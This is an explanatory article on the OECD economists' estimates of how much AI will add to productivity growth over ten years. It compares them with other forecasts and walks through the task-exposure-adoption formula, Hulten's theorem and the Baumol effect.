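# The OECD's estimates of AI's effect on productivity growth

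## What the OECD estimated, and the forecasts it answered

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based body of 38 mostly rich countries. Since 2024, a small group of its economists has published estimates of how much artificial intelligence (AI) will add to productivity growth over ten years. The best-known estimate comes from *Miracle or Myth*, a November 2024 paper in which Filippucci, Gal and Schief asked whether the large gains workers get from AI on single tasks can raise the growth of a whole economy.

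There was reason to doubt it. Studies had found that customer-service agents, consultants and programmers worked markedly better with AI, but they do only a small part of an economy's work, and official surveys found that just 5 to 15% of firms used it. Productivity had also been growing slowly across the OECD, by about 1 to 1.5% a year over the past decades. The OECD reports that in 2024 labour productivity grew by less than 1% in more than half of its member countries.

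### Two measures of productivity

Forecasters use two productivity measures whose figures look alike. Labour productivity is output per hour worked or per worker. A bakery that buys a second oven raises its labour productivity because each baker now makes more loaves. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. The new oven counts as an input, so TFP rises only if the bakery gets more bread from the same bakers and ovens.

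A rise in TFP usually brings a larger rise in labour productivity. If AI lets a firm produce more with the same staff and equipment, equipment becomes more profitable, so the firm buys more of it and output per worker rises further. In the OECD economists' figures, the labour-productivity gain is about one and a half times the TFP gain.

They state both as an annual contribution, meaning the percentage points that AI adds to yearly growth, averaged over ten years. An extra half point a year raises output by about 5% after ten years. If output per worker grows by 1% a year, each worker produces 10.5% more at the end of the decade; if it grows by 1.5%, each produces 16.1% more. The country keeps that extra output even if growth then drops back to 1%.

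### The papers

Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief work in the OECD's Economics Department, where Gal is deputy head of a research division. Katharina Laengle, a trade economist in the same department, joined them for two of the later papers. The series runs as follows, with numbers from the OECD Artificial Intelligence Papers:

- April 2024, number 15: Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of Artificial Intelligence on productivity, distribution and growth*, reviewed the early evidence and judged the long-run gains uncertain.
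- November 2024, number 29: *Miracle or Myth* gave the first estimates, chiefly for the United States.
- June 2025, number 41: Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, extended the method to the seven large economies of that group.
- December 2025, number 51: Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Global Productivity Divide*, asked, mostly without new calculations, what poorer countries stand to gain.
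- March 2026, number 57: Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, added international trade and covered the OECD and G20 countries.
- 2026, in a journal of the American Economic Association: Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, returned to the United States with projections for 65 industries.

"The OECD's estimate" is shorthand for what a handful of its staff have calculated. The numbered papers are working papers, which the OECD warns readers not to report as its official view or that of its member countries.

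The OECD's 2024 paper estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the United States, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth, depending mainly on how many firms adopt AI and how much the technology can do. Over ten years, the labour productivity gains compound to between 4 and 9%. The annual gains are large for economies growing at 1 to 1.5%, but somewhat smaller than those from computers and the internet. Those technologies added about 1 to 1.5 points a year to US labour productivity growth between 1995 and 2005, according to the estimate that Chaar and colleagues use for comparison.

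The estimates for the United States have risen gradually since then. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), a journal article published in spring, gave a range of 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points of TFP growth, and the 2026 study of 65 industries has a maximum of 0.9. That maximum is 50% higher than the 2024 maximum for TFP, though it is easy to confuse with the earlier upper figure for labour productivity.

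### Forecasts built up from single tasks

In slides on *Miracle or Myth*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief sort the earlier forecasts by their starting point. Some economists, like the OECD group, start with measured gains on particular tasks and add them up. Others start with an aggregate production function, an equation that gives an economy's total output from its capital, labour and technology, and ask how AI would change it.

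Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the lowest of the prominent forecasts. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he multiplies the share of tasks that AI will affect within ten years by the average cost saving on those tasks. He gets a rise in TFP of at most 0.66% over the decade, or about 0.06 percentage points a year. He thinks even this may be too high, because the early studies looked at tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Correcting for harder tasks lowers the total to 0.53%.

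With the extra investment included, Acemoglu's main estimate implies that GDP will be 0.93 to 1.16% higher after ten years. That is about 0.1 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year, a quarter of the OECD group's lowest figure. His estimate is lower partly because he assumes about half the average saving on an affected task that they do. He also points out that people have to consume less to fund the extra investment.

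In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion of the Collège de France and Simon Bunel of the Banque de France use Acemoglu's formula but change three of its four inputs. They assume that AI could help with 60% of tasks, that using it will be profitable in half of those, and that it will then cut labour costs by 40%. They keep Acemoglu's figure of 57% for labour's share of value added. Multiplying the four inputs gives a TFP gain of 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year, ten times his result. This is equivalent to about 1 point a year of labour productivity growth, the figure Filippucci and colleagues use when they compare forecasts.

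Aghion and Bunel call 0.68 points their median estimate, but two of the three inputs they changed are at or near the top of the ranges they consider plausible. Those ranges are 18.5 to 68% for the share of tasks AI could help with, 23 to 80% for the share of those tasks where using it is profitable, and 27 to 40% for the cost saving. The midpoints would give about 0.43 points of TFP growth a year, in the middle of the OECD group's range. These estimates all use the same formula, so the disagreement with Acemoglu is about the evidence for three numbers. The evidence available in 2024 was consistent with anything from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year.

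Aghion and Bunel also tried a cruder method that needs no task studies. Labour productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8 to 3.1% a year when electricity spread through industry in the 1920s. In the United States it rose from 1.4 to 2.2% a year between 1996 and 2007, as computers and the internet spread. If AI repeats one of these episodes, it will add between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points a year. This method assumes that AI is as important a technology as electricity or the computer, which is disputed. Growth later fell back in both episodes, and they expect the same with AI once firms have finished adopting it, unless it also speeds up the discovery of new ideas. Neither of their estimates includes that effect.

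The investment bank Goldman Sachs and the consultancy McKinsey published much larger numbers in 2023. Goldman Sachs forecast that generative AI would add 1.5 points a year to US labour productivity growth, according to Chaar and colleagues. Its economists also started from tasks, but without a formal model of the economy to add them up. Acemoglu reports McKinsey's estimate that AI and other automation technologies together could add 1.5 to 3.4 points a year to GDP growth in advanced economies. If employment stays the same, this range can be compared with the productivity forecasts, because a point of GDP growth is then a point of labour productivity growth. But the range includes technologies other than AI, so the AI part must be smaller.

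Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London based his estimates on how much firms invest in software, data and other intangible assets. His central estimate is as much as 1 percentage point of labour productivity growth a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe, according to MS2Discovery, an institute at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada. These figures are useful because they don't rely on the task formula, and the American one is just above the top of the OECD group's 2024 range.

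| Forecast | Published figure | Labour productivity, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP up 0.66% over ten years | about 0.1 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2024 | TFP, 0.25 to 0.6 points a year | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Aghion and Bunel, task formula | TFP, 0.68 points a year | about 1 |
| Aghion and Bunel, past technologies | labour productivity, 0.8 to 1.3 points a year | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Goldman Sachs | labour productivity, 1.5 points a year | 1.5 |
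| McKinsey | GDP, 1.5 to 3.4 points a year | 1.5 to 3.4, including other automation |

### Forecasts built on aggregate production functions

Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek argued for an AI-powered productivity boom in a 2023 essay for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They reasoned from the economy as a whole, but their estimate is close to the higher task-based forecasts. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe it as comparable in size to Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points.

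In the trade paper, Filippucci and colleagues cite Philip Trammell and Korinek for the possibility that growth becomes much faster and keeps accelerating if AI matches or surpasses people at every cognitive task. In an ordinary production function, each additional machine adds less output than the one before because the number of workers is limited. If AI can do the workers' part, new capital also supplies labour, and that limit weakens or disappears. If AI does researchers' work as well, technology improves faster. Adding up task gains measured in 2023 could not produce this outcome, because each gain counts once and applies to a fixed share of tasks. Anyone who thinks AI of that kind is likely within ten years will therefore find the OECD group's range far too low, and better data on customer-service agents will not resolve that disagreement.

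### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and Charles Jones, with three co-authors, published a working paper in September 2026 for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic. They ran one model of the US economy under three sets of assumptions about how much work AI can do, how widely people use it, and how much it helps. The scenarios begin in 2024, and the results are for the start of 2030. The last row of the table converts their GDP figures into an average annual contribution over those six years.

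| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the preceding year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average addition to GDP growth, points a year | 0.3 | 1.3 | 4.7 |

Korinek and colleagues describe the modest case as slightly above Acemoglu's estimate and of the same order as the OECD figures. The comparison with the OECD fits the bottom of its range better than the top. If AI added 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points a year from the start of 2024, output per worker in 2030 would be 2.4 to 5.5% higher than without it. The upper figure is a little over halfway from the modest case to the substantial one. This calculation probably overstates the OECD figures for 2030, though, because it assumes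 a steady pace, while the OECD group expects adoption to start slowly and then speed up.

The economists match the substantial case to the forecasts of Goldman Sachs, McKinsey, and Aghion and Bunel. That case is also roughly what the American public expects. In August 2026, the pollster Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults about AI's abilities, use and benefits for the study. When the economists fed the answers into their model, the median result was a GDP 8.6% higher in 2030, and the middle half of respondents' answers implied increases of 3% to 19%.

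The extreme case has no counterpart among the task-based forecasts. In it, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, labour's share of national income falls from 60 to 45%, and nearly 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed. Faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030 in all three cases, although the economists consider that a likely lower bound because they left out some of the ways AI and research could speed each other up. Nearly all of the 32% comes from the same factors that Acemoglu and the OECD group use, with much higher values.

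Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to the three cases. The cases all start from the same measurements of AI use in mid-2026 and differ little before 2027, so the small effects in economic data so far are consistent with any of them.

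## How the gain in each sector is calculated

Acemoglu applies his formula to the economy as a whole. Filippucci and colleagues apply a version of it to each sector separately, because AI can do far more for a bank than for a farm. For every sector they multiply three numbers:

sector's TFP gain over ten years = task-level gain × exposure × adoption

The task-level gain is the rise in productivity when a worker does a particular task with AI. Exposure is the share of the sector's tasks that AI could help complete much faster. Adoption is the share of firms that will regularly use AI in their core business functions at the end of the decade. Doubling any one of the three doubles the result, so a 10% error in any of them produces a 10% error in the result.

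### The gain on a single task

The OECD economists assume that AI makes workers 30% more productive on the tasks it can help with. They took this figure from experiments with early AI tools, which found gains ranging from 14% in customer service to 56% in coding. The economist Alex Imas describes most of these experiments in his research survey *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, updated to March 2026.

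Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a software company that gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant in stages, and they compared agents who had it with those still waiting. Across 5,172 agents, the assistant raised issues resolved per hour by 14 to 15%. Less experienced agents gained 30 to 35%, and the most skilled gained almost nothing. Sida Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a small web server, and those with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished in 56% less time. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 444 professionals writing tasks such as press releases. Those with ChatGPT took about 40% less time, and graders who didn't know who had used it rated their work more highly.

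These percentages are not directly comparable, because the 14% is a rise in issues resolved per hour, while the 56% is a cut in the time a task takes. A programmer who needs only 44% of the time can complete about 126% more tasks. Filippucci, Gal and Schief list seven studies in the *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"*, with an average effect of 37%, or 31% without the coding studies. When they convert all the results to increases in output, the averages rise to 57% and 41%. They therefore call their 30% figure relatively conservative.

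Converting time savings into gains in output per hour supports the OECD's case less than it seems to. Suppose someone spends half the week writing and half in meetings, and every piece of writing needs its own meeting. If AI cuts writing time by 40%, the same work takes 80% of a week, so this person can do 25% more work overall. Multiplying the 40% time saving by the half of the job it affects gives 20%, which is slightly too low. Converting the time saving first gives a 67% gain in writing output per hour, and half of that is 33%, which is further off. For jobs like this, the unconverted time savings suit the formula better, and 30% is a middling assumption.

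In 2024 the economists gave a different reason for the figure: the most precise estimates averaged about 30%. The three most precise in their appendix average 28%. One of these is a 39% improvement in the quality of answers, not their number. It comes from an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to management consultants, and it covers only work the researchers judged to be within the model's abilities. On a task they judged to be beyond those abilities, consultants with AI did 19 percentage points worse than those without it.

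Newer experiments have widened the range of estimates. Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues (2025) analysed three trials of Copilot among nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with the tool completed 26% more pull requests, which are batches of code changes submitted for review. This is a useful correction to the 126% from the web-server experiment, because these developers were using the same product in their ordinary jobs. In a 2025 trial by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on software they knew well. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, though afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. The sample was small and the tools have since improved, but the result is a good reason to distrust estimates based on workers' own reports of time saved.

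Other recent results are well above 30%. In a Swedish breast-cancer screening trial of 105,934 women, published in 2026, AI support cut the number of readings by radiologists by 44%, and screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group. For legal work, Filippucci and colleagues cite gains of 34 to 140% from a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues. Guillermo Cruces and colleagues (2026) gave a business problem to 1,174 adults in Argentina and found that an AI assistant raised everyone's scores and closed about three quarters of the gap between more and less educated people. Their results are in standard deviations of a test score, so they can't be converted to a percentage for the formula.

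Workers who finish faster with AI may also learn less, which a measure of their productivity that day would miss. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2025) had 52 software engineers learn a new programming library. The half with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that was not statistically significant, and scored 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for the others.

The evidence up to early 2026 therefore doesn't rule out 30% as an average for people working with an AI assistant. There is much less evidence about AI agents, which carry out long pieces of work by themselves. Imas judged in March 2026 that tools such as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code were too new for their effects to show up in the figures.

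### The share of tasks that AI can help with

The OECD group takes its measure of exposure from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). *GPTs are GPTs* rates tasks from O*NET, a US database that lists what people in each occupation do. A task counts as exposed if a large language model could cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering quality.

The test has two versions. Baseline exposure covers tasks that a 2023 language model could speed up this much by itself. The expanded-capabilities version adds tasks that would need additional software built on top of the model. One example in the raters' instructions was a program that grades a pile of essays using a teacher's rubric. This version also counts systems that recognise images.

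Eloundou and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 rate the tasks. Filippucci and colleagues use the human ratings, because GPT-4's answers varied somewhat with the wording of the question. They first work out the share of exposed tasks in each occupation, then average those shares across each sector, weighting each occupation by the number of people who work in it. A construction industry with many managers and clerks therefore has higher exposure than one made up mostly of bricklayers. Across the OECD and G20 countries, baseline exposure in construction ranges from about 10% to 20%.

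Filippucci and colleagues report in a policy brief that about 50% of tasks in finance, information technology, publishing and professional services in the G7 are exposed to AI at baseline, and up to 80% with expanded AI capabilities. In agriculture, mining and construction, the range is about 10 to 30%.

These ratings don't fit well with the 30% gain. Halving the time a task takes doubles output per hour, so every exposed task should by definition offer a gain of at least 100%. The economists count less than a third of that, and they count nothing for a task that AI would speed up by only a quarter. Both choices lower the result. One defence is that the raters judged what is technically possible, while the experiments measured what workers achieved, which is usually less. Eloundou and colleagues warn that technical feasibility doesn't guarantee higher productivity.

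A high exposure score doesn't guarantee that workers use AI. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of US workers about the tasks they use generative AI for. They report that exposure scores explain some, but far from all, of the differences in use between occupations and tasks. The OECD group's ranking of sectors is therefore less certain than its precise percentages make it seem.

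### How many firms will use it

*Miracle or Myth* bases its projections of AI adoption over ten years on how earlier general-purpose technologies spread among American firms. It counts from when a user-friendly version of each technology appeared, which it takes to be the electric motor for electricity, the IBM PC for computers and ChatGPT for AI. After ten years, 23% of firms were using electricity, and about 40% were using computers and the internet. The paper uses these figures as its low and high adoption rates. The later papers added a faster path modelled on mobile phones.

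Once the three inputs are known, each sector's gain can be calculated in one line. The 11% exposure figure for agriculture is the OECD group's baseline for the United States, and the other exposure figures are rounded figures for the G7.

| Sector and assumptions | Calculation | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Highly exposed service, baseline exposure, low adoption | 30% × 50% × 23% | 3.45% |
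| Highly exposed service, expanded capabilities, high adoption | 30% × 80% × 40% | 9.6% |
| Agriculture, baseline exposure, low adoption | 30% × 11% × 23% | 0.76% |
| Manual sector, expanded capabilities, high adoption | 30% × 30% × 40% | 3.6% |

A highly exposed service gains nearly three times as much in the second row as in the first, because higher exposure multiplies the gain by 1.6 and higher adoption multiplies it by 1.74. The economists keep the task-level gain at 30% in all their main scenarios, so their published range reflects uncertainty about how widely AI will be useful and how many firms will use it, but not about how much it helps with each task.

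The formula also treats a firm that has adopted AI as using it for every exposed task. Filippucci and colleagues would prefer to measure use task by task, but official surveys don't collect that data, so they measure whether firms use AI in core functions. Bick and colleagues found that within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use generative AI. If that pattern persists inside firms, 40% adoption by firms will mean that AI is used for much less than 40% of the exposed work. The formula leaves out a smaller effect in the other direction, from employees who use AI in firms that haven't built it into their core business.

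### Why Acemoglu gets less from almost the same evidence

Acemoglu starts with a task-level gain of 27%, the average of the customer-service and writing experiments. He treats this as a saving on labour costs only. Labour receives about 57% of value added, so he scales the gain down to about 15%. The OECD group treats its full 30% gain as a gain in TFP.

The exposure figures below come from *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025), the paper Haskel's forecast is based on. The table uses the low adoption rate for the OECD group.

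| | Acemoglu | OECD group |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on an affected task | 27% × 57% = 15% | 30% |
| Share of tasks exposed | 20% | 35% |
| Adoption after ten years | 23% | 23% |
| Product | 0.7% | 2.4% |

The product for Acemoglu differs slightly from his published 0.66% because the inputs are rounded. The OECD group's product is about 3.4 times as large. The treatment of labour costs accounts for a factor of 1.75, exposure accounts for another 1.75, and the rest comes from using 30% instead of 27%. Both start from the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, so the gap in exposure must come from how they turn those ratings into a share of the economy. They use the same adoption rate, although Acemoglu's 23% comes from a study of how often computer vision, a different kind of AI, would be worth its cost. The OECD economists also cite that study to support their low rate.

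The OECD justifies applying the gain from the experiments in full on the grounds that a programmer who finishes a task sooner also frees the computer and the office space sooner. The firm gets more output from the same workers and equipment, which is a rise in total factor productivity (TFP).

This argument is convincing for a consultancy, where most of the equipment is laptops and desks, but much less so for a telephone company. If AI lets a telephone company's support staff handle 30% more calls, its cables and masts still carry no more traffic. Yet the OECD group applies the exposure figure, which describes what workers do, to the productivity of the whole sector, including its equipment. Telecommunications is one of the group's five most exposed sectors. Acemoglu's scaling avoids this problem but understates the gain in offices. If the OECD group scaled its gain the way he does, its 2.4%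 would fall to 1.4%, still twice his figure. The best answer is probably between the two and varies by sector.

Bontadini and colleagues raise a different problem with the expanded-capabilities figures. National accounts treat software as capital, so if AI can speed up a task only after a firm has bought or built additional software, part of the gain comes from investment, which TFP is supposed to exclude. The OECD group's labour-productivity figures add the effect of extra investment to the TFP gain, so they may count some of the same software twice. The trade paper also leaves out the cost of producing AI. The term TFP therefore fits the baseline figures better than the higher ones.

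### AI held at its 2023 abilities

Almost everything in the calculation describes AI as it was in 2023 or earlier. The customer-service experiment used an assistant from 2020 and 2021, and Peng's programmers used Copilot in 2022. The exposure ratings refer to the language models of 2023, and "expanded capabilities" means more software around those models, not better models. The economists apply these figures to a period that ends in 2034. The obvious objection is that a ten-year forecast should allow for AI to improve.

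Critics can similarly argue that the assumed adoption rates are too low. Newer technologies have tended to spread faster than older ones, and firms can start using a chatbot without rewiring a factory. More than half of households had the internet ten years after it became easy to use. Filippucci and colleagues accepted in *Miracle or Myth* that even a 40% adoption rate might be somewhat conservative.

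On abilities, they replied that they aimed to study the effects of current AI. They said better systems might bring larger or more widespread gains, but it was too early to assess whether or how far this would happen. Acemoglu (2024) defended a similar choice in a column for Project Syndicate, arguing that most of the economic effects of the next decade must come from existing technologies and improvements to them. This is a reasonable argument for focusing on existing technologies, but it doesn't justify assuming that they won't improve.

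Even in 2024 the economists could have let the task-level gain change over time. Their appendix cites experiments by Ali Merali from that year as evidence that gains can rise as models become more powerful. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, assumes that AI's savings on labour costs will grow from 25% to 40% as systems improve, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026). Any assumption about the gain's future path is a guess, including the assumption that it will stay constant.

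By late 2026 the first reply is out of date, because AI agents now do programming work that the 2023 raters could only have imagined a person doing with some help. When an agent completes a task alone, it saves far more than 30% of the time. The work that people still have to do limits the overall gain. If AI took over half of a job completely and used none of the worker's time, the worker could do at most twice as much of the whole job. Better AI would raise the estimates for banks and consultancies mostly through the task-level gain, since their exposure is already up to 80% and can't exceed 100%. Raising that gain from 30% to 60% would double the 9.6% in the worked example to 19.2%. Exposure has more room to grow in manual sectors, though much of that growth depends on robots.

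The economists' reply on adoption has held up better. They argued that to use AI in core functions, rather than for occasional emails, firms must invest in data, skills and new ways of working, and need time to learn what works. Kristina McElheran and colleagues found this pattern in US manufacturing, in research presented at the American Economic Association's *AI and Productivity* session (2026). Factories that adopted industrial AI became less productive and less profitable at first and gained later, and older businesses suffered most. Those systems were not language models, and the data end in 2021, but firms adopting language models have much the same need to reorganise production. Imas cites a Boston Consulting Group survey in which only 36% of workers felt properly trained to use AI.

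The part of that reply about prices has weakened. In 2024 the economists worried that AI companies were selling their services at unsustainable discounts, and that higher prices might later slow adoption. In the trade paper, Filippucci and colleagues report that the price of AI of a given quality had fallen by about 80% in two years. Prices could still rise if subsidies end, but they would have to rise fivefold to return to their earlier level. Filippucci and colleagues keep the task-level gain at 30% in that paper.

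## How sector gains add up to growth in the US economy

To get a national figure, the OECD has to weight each sector's gain. Sectors buy from one another, so a gain in one also lowers costs in others, and the sector's share of GDP can understate its contribution.

### Hulten's theorem

The economist Charles Hulten worked out the right weights in 1978. As Haskel (2025) explains on his blog, Hulten began from the fact that some inputs are themselves products. Higher efficiency raises output, part of that output goes into making other things, and output rises again. Hulten's theorem covers this whole chain with one set of weights, as long as the changes are small:

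growth in economy-wide TFP = sum over all sectors of (sector's sales ÷ GDP) × (growth in sector's TFP)

Suppose law firms sell $50 billion of advice a year, all of it to banks, and banks sell $100 billion of services to households. GDP is $100 billion, because it counts only what reaches final buyers. If law firms become 2% more productive, the same advice costs about $1 billion less to provide, which is 1% of GDP. The theorem gives the same answer, because law firms' sales are half of GDP and half of 2% is 1%. If banks also become 2% more productive, they add another 2%, because their sales equal GDP. Total productivity rises by 3%, although neither sector improved by more than 2%.

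Filippucci and colleagues call the extra amount an input-output multiplier. It is fully justified only if AI saves on everything a sector uses. If AI only makes a bank's own staff faster, the bank still pays the same legal fees. Its gain then applies only to the value it adds itself, which is half its sales, so the right weight is its share of GDP. The multiplier seems to matter little in the OECD figures. Multiplying the three inputs for the whole economy, with average exposure of 35%, gave 2.4% over ten years. That is about 0.24 percentage points a year, which matches the group's lowest estimate before rounding.

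### The Baumol effect

Hulten's theorem weights sectors by their sales shares in the starting year, but those shares change if some sectors improve much faster than others. Between 1995 and 2007, US makers of computers and electronics raised their TFP by around 800%, yet their share of the economy fell from 2.2% to 1.7%, according to slides by Filippucci and colleagues. Prices fell so far that people bought much more computing with a smaller share of their income.

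This is the Baumol effect, described by the economist William Baumol in 1967, in which sectors with slow productivity growth come to make up more of the economy and hold back overall productivity growth. Its size depends on the elasticity of substitution, or how readily buyers switch between goods when relative prices change. At an elasticity of one, buyers respond to a lower price by buying just enough more to keep their spending on the good the same, so there is no drag. Below one, they buy less than that, and the improving sector shrinks as a share of GDP. Above one, the sector's share grows and the effect adds to overall productivity growth.

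To estimate the drag, the OECD economists adapted a model that David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi published in 2019. Each sector produces its output *y* according to this equation:

y = A × [ω L^((θ−1)/θ) + (1−ω) X^((θ−1)/θ)]^(θ/(θ−1))

Here *A* is the sector's productivity, which AI raises. *L* is labour and capital, which the model treats as a single input, and *X* is everything the sector buys from other sectors. The weight *ω* reflects how much the sector relies on *L*, and *θ* is the elasticity of substitution between *L* and *X*. A similar equation combines what households buy from each sector, *c*, into total output *Y*:

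Y = [sum over all sectors of α c^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Of the elasticities, *σ* matters most for the Baumol effect. The economists set the weights to match the actual size of each sector and its purchases from the others. They take most elasticities from earlier research, but in some scenarios they set *σ* very low to see how much the Baumol effect could slow growth. They also choose whether labour and capital can move between sectors. Prices then adjust until each sector sells all it produces.

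### A two-sector illustration

A simple case, which is an illustration and not an OECD result, shows how these choices interact. An economy has 100 workers, half in legal work and half in building. AI doubles productivity in legal work and does nothing for building. Total output then rises as follows:

| Elasticity of substitution | Workers can change sector | Workers cannot change sector |
|---|---|---|
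| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 33% |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 33% | 0% |

In the bottom row, every building needs exactly one set of legal papers. If lawyers cannot become builders, the economy produces twice as many sets as it can use and completes no more buildings than before. If they can, 33 people do the legal work, 67 build, and the economy completes a third more buildings.

The economy gains when workers leave the sector where productivity is growing fastest, although a common way of breaking down productivity growth records such moves as a loss. Filippucci and colleagues prove in their appendix that, in a competitive economy, preventing the moves makes the Baumol effect worse. If lawyers cannot change sectors, they produce more legal work, but its price has to fall further for the extra work to sell. At an elasticity of 0.5, legal work falls from 50% of GDP to 41% if workers can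 move and to 33% if they cannot.

The OECD group expects gains that are much smaller and more even than a doubling in one sector, so the drag is smaller too. If a quarter of the economy gains 9.6% and the rest 3.6% (the earlier figures for a highly exposed service and a manual sector with high adoption), total output rises by 5.1% at an elasticity of one. With fixed proportions, it rises by 5.0% if workers can move between sectors, but by only 3.6%, the same as in the slower sectors, if they cannot.

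The Baumol effect is a bigger problem for forecasts of much faster growth. Even if productivity in that quarter of the economy rose without limit and workers could change jobs freely, total output could rise by at most a third if nothing else improved and people bought goods and services in fixed proportions. Real buyers are more flexible, but AI that does only office work would still run into this constraint long before AI that also does physical work.

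### The five scenarios

In 2024, Filippucci and colleagues ran the model for the United States with five sets of assumptions. The first three rows below show their main scenarios, which give the published range of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year.

| Scenario | Task-level gain | Exposure | Adoption | Demand; movement of labour and capital | Effect on annual TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
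| Low adoption | 30% | baseline | 23% | elasticity near 1; free | about 0.25 points |
| High adoption, expanded capabilities | 30% | expanded | 40% | elasticity near 1; free | about 0.6 points |
| Uneven gains and frictions | 30% | expanded | 40% on average, higher in knowledge-intensive sectors | very low elasticity; none | between 0.25 and 0.6 points |
| Very large, concentrated gains | 100% in the most exposed sectors, 14% elsewhere | baseline | 40% | very low elasticity; none | Baumol effect removes a third of the gain |
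| AI with robotics | 30% | expanded, plus physical tasks | 40% | very low elasticity; none | more than 0.6 points, with no Baumol effect |

The scenario with uneven gains is hard to interpret because it changes the pattern of adoption, the elasticity and the movement of workers at once. *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) reports ten-year gains of up to 15 to 20% in knowledge-intensive services. With a 30% task-level gain and 80% exposure, those gains require adoption of about 63 to 83% in those services, far above the 40% average. The paper also suggests that demand for services such as law and accounting may respond little to price, which is plausible, since few clients would buy more audits if the price fell. The scenario's assumption that nobody changes sector for ten years is much less plausible, so it probably overstates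 the drag.

The scenario with concentrated gains is modeled on the computer boom of 1995 to 2005, when a few industries made most of the progress. In the slides, the 100% gain applies to tasks in three sectors, while the 2024 column describes TFP doubling in four. At 50% exposure and 40% adoption, a 100% task-level gain raises a sector's TFP by only 20%, far less than a doubling. When robots are included, the Baumol effect disappears because productivity rises on farms and building sites as well as in banks.

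### From TFP to labour productivity

Because the model treats labour and capital as one input, it leaves out the extra investment that AI encourages. The economists account for this afterwards by multiplying the TFP result by 1.5, which they call a standard long-run multiplier. This raises 0.24 to 0.36 and 0.62 to 0.93, before rounding.

The multiplier of 1.5 follows from a textbook assumption that capital eventually grows in line with output. A 1% rise in TFP raises output by 1% directly, and capital then grows too, which raises output further. If capital earns a third of income, the total rise is 1% ÷ (1 − ⅓), or 1.5%. With Acemoglu's labour share of 57%, the same calculation would give a multiplier of 1.75. But the full rise may take more than ten years, because firms need time to finish investing, especially if they adopt AI late in the decade. A multiplier of 1.5 is therefore reasonable,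 but the labour-productivity figures are less certain than the TFP figures they are based on.

### Why the top estimate rose to 0.9

In their May 2026 study of 65 industries, published in *AEA Papers and Proceedings*, Filippucci and colleagues raised the maximum while keeping the task-level gain at 30%. As in the calculation with 9.6% and 3.6% gains, they find that the Baumol effect stays small if either the elasticity of substitution is large enough or labour and capital can move freely.

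The most likely reason for the higher maximum is faster adoption, although the economists do not say so. In 2024 they assumed that 23 to 40% of firms would adopt AI. By 2025, Filippucci and colleagues were projecting 30 to about 60% for the United States by 2034. Raising adoption from 40 to 60% multiplies the old maximum of 0.62 by 1.5, which gives 0.93. Raising it from 23 to 30% increases the old minimum from 0.24 to 0.31. These results match the range of 0.3 to 0.9 in the January 2026 abstract on the American Economic Association website. The higher estimate therefore seems to reflect an added scenario in which more firms use AI, rather than greater optimism about what AI can do.

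### US productivity since 2022

Recorded productivity growth has picked up by about as much as the OECD group projected. Syverson (2026), writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, estimates that output per hour has grown about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s. The difference of 0.7 percentage points is within the group's 2024 range of 0.4 to 0.9 points for labour productivity.

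AI can't have caused all of the faster productivity growth, because it began before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and the OECD group expects AI's contribution to be small at first. Syverson points out that new businesses and job changes also increased around the same time, as the pandemic eased. He thinks AI may be contributing now even if something else started the acceleration.

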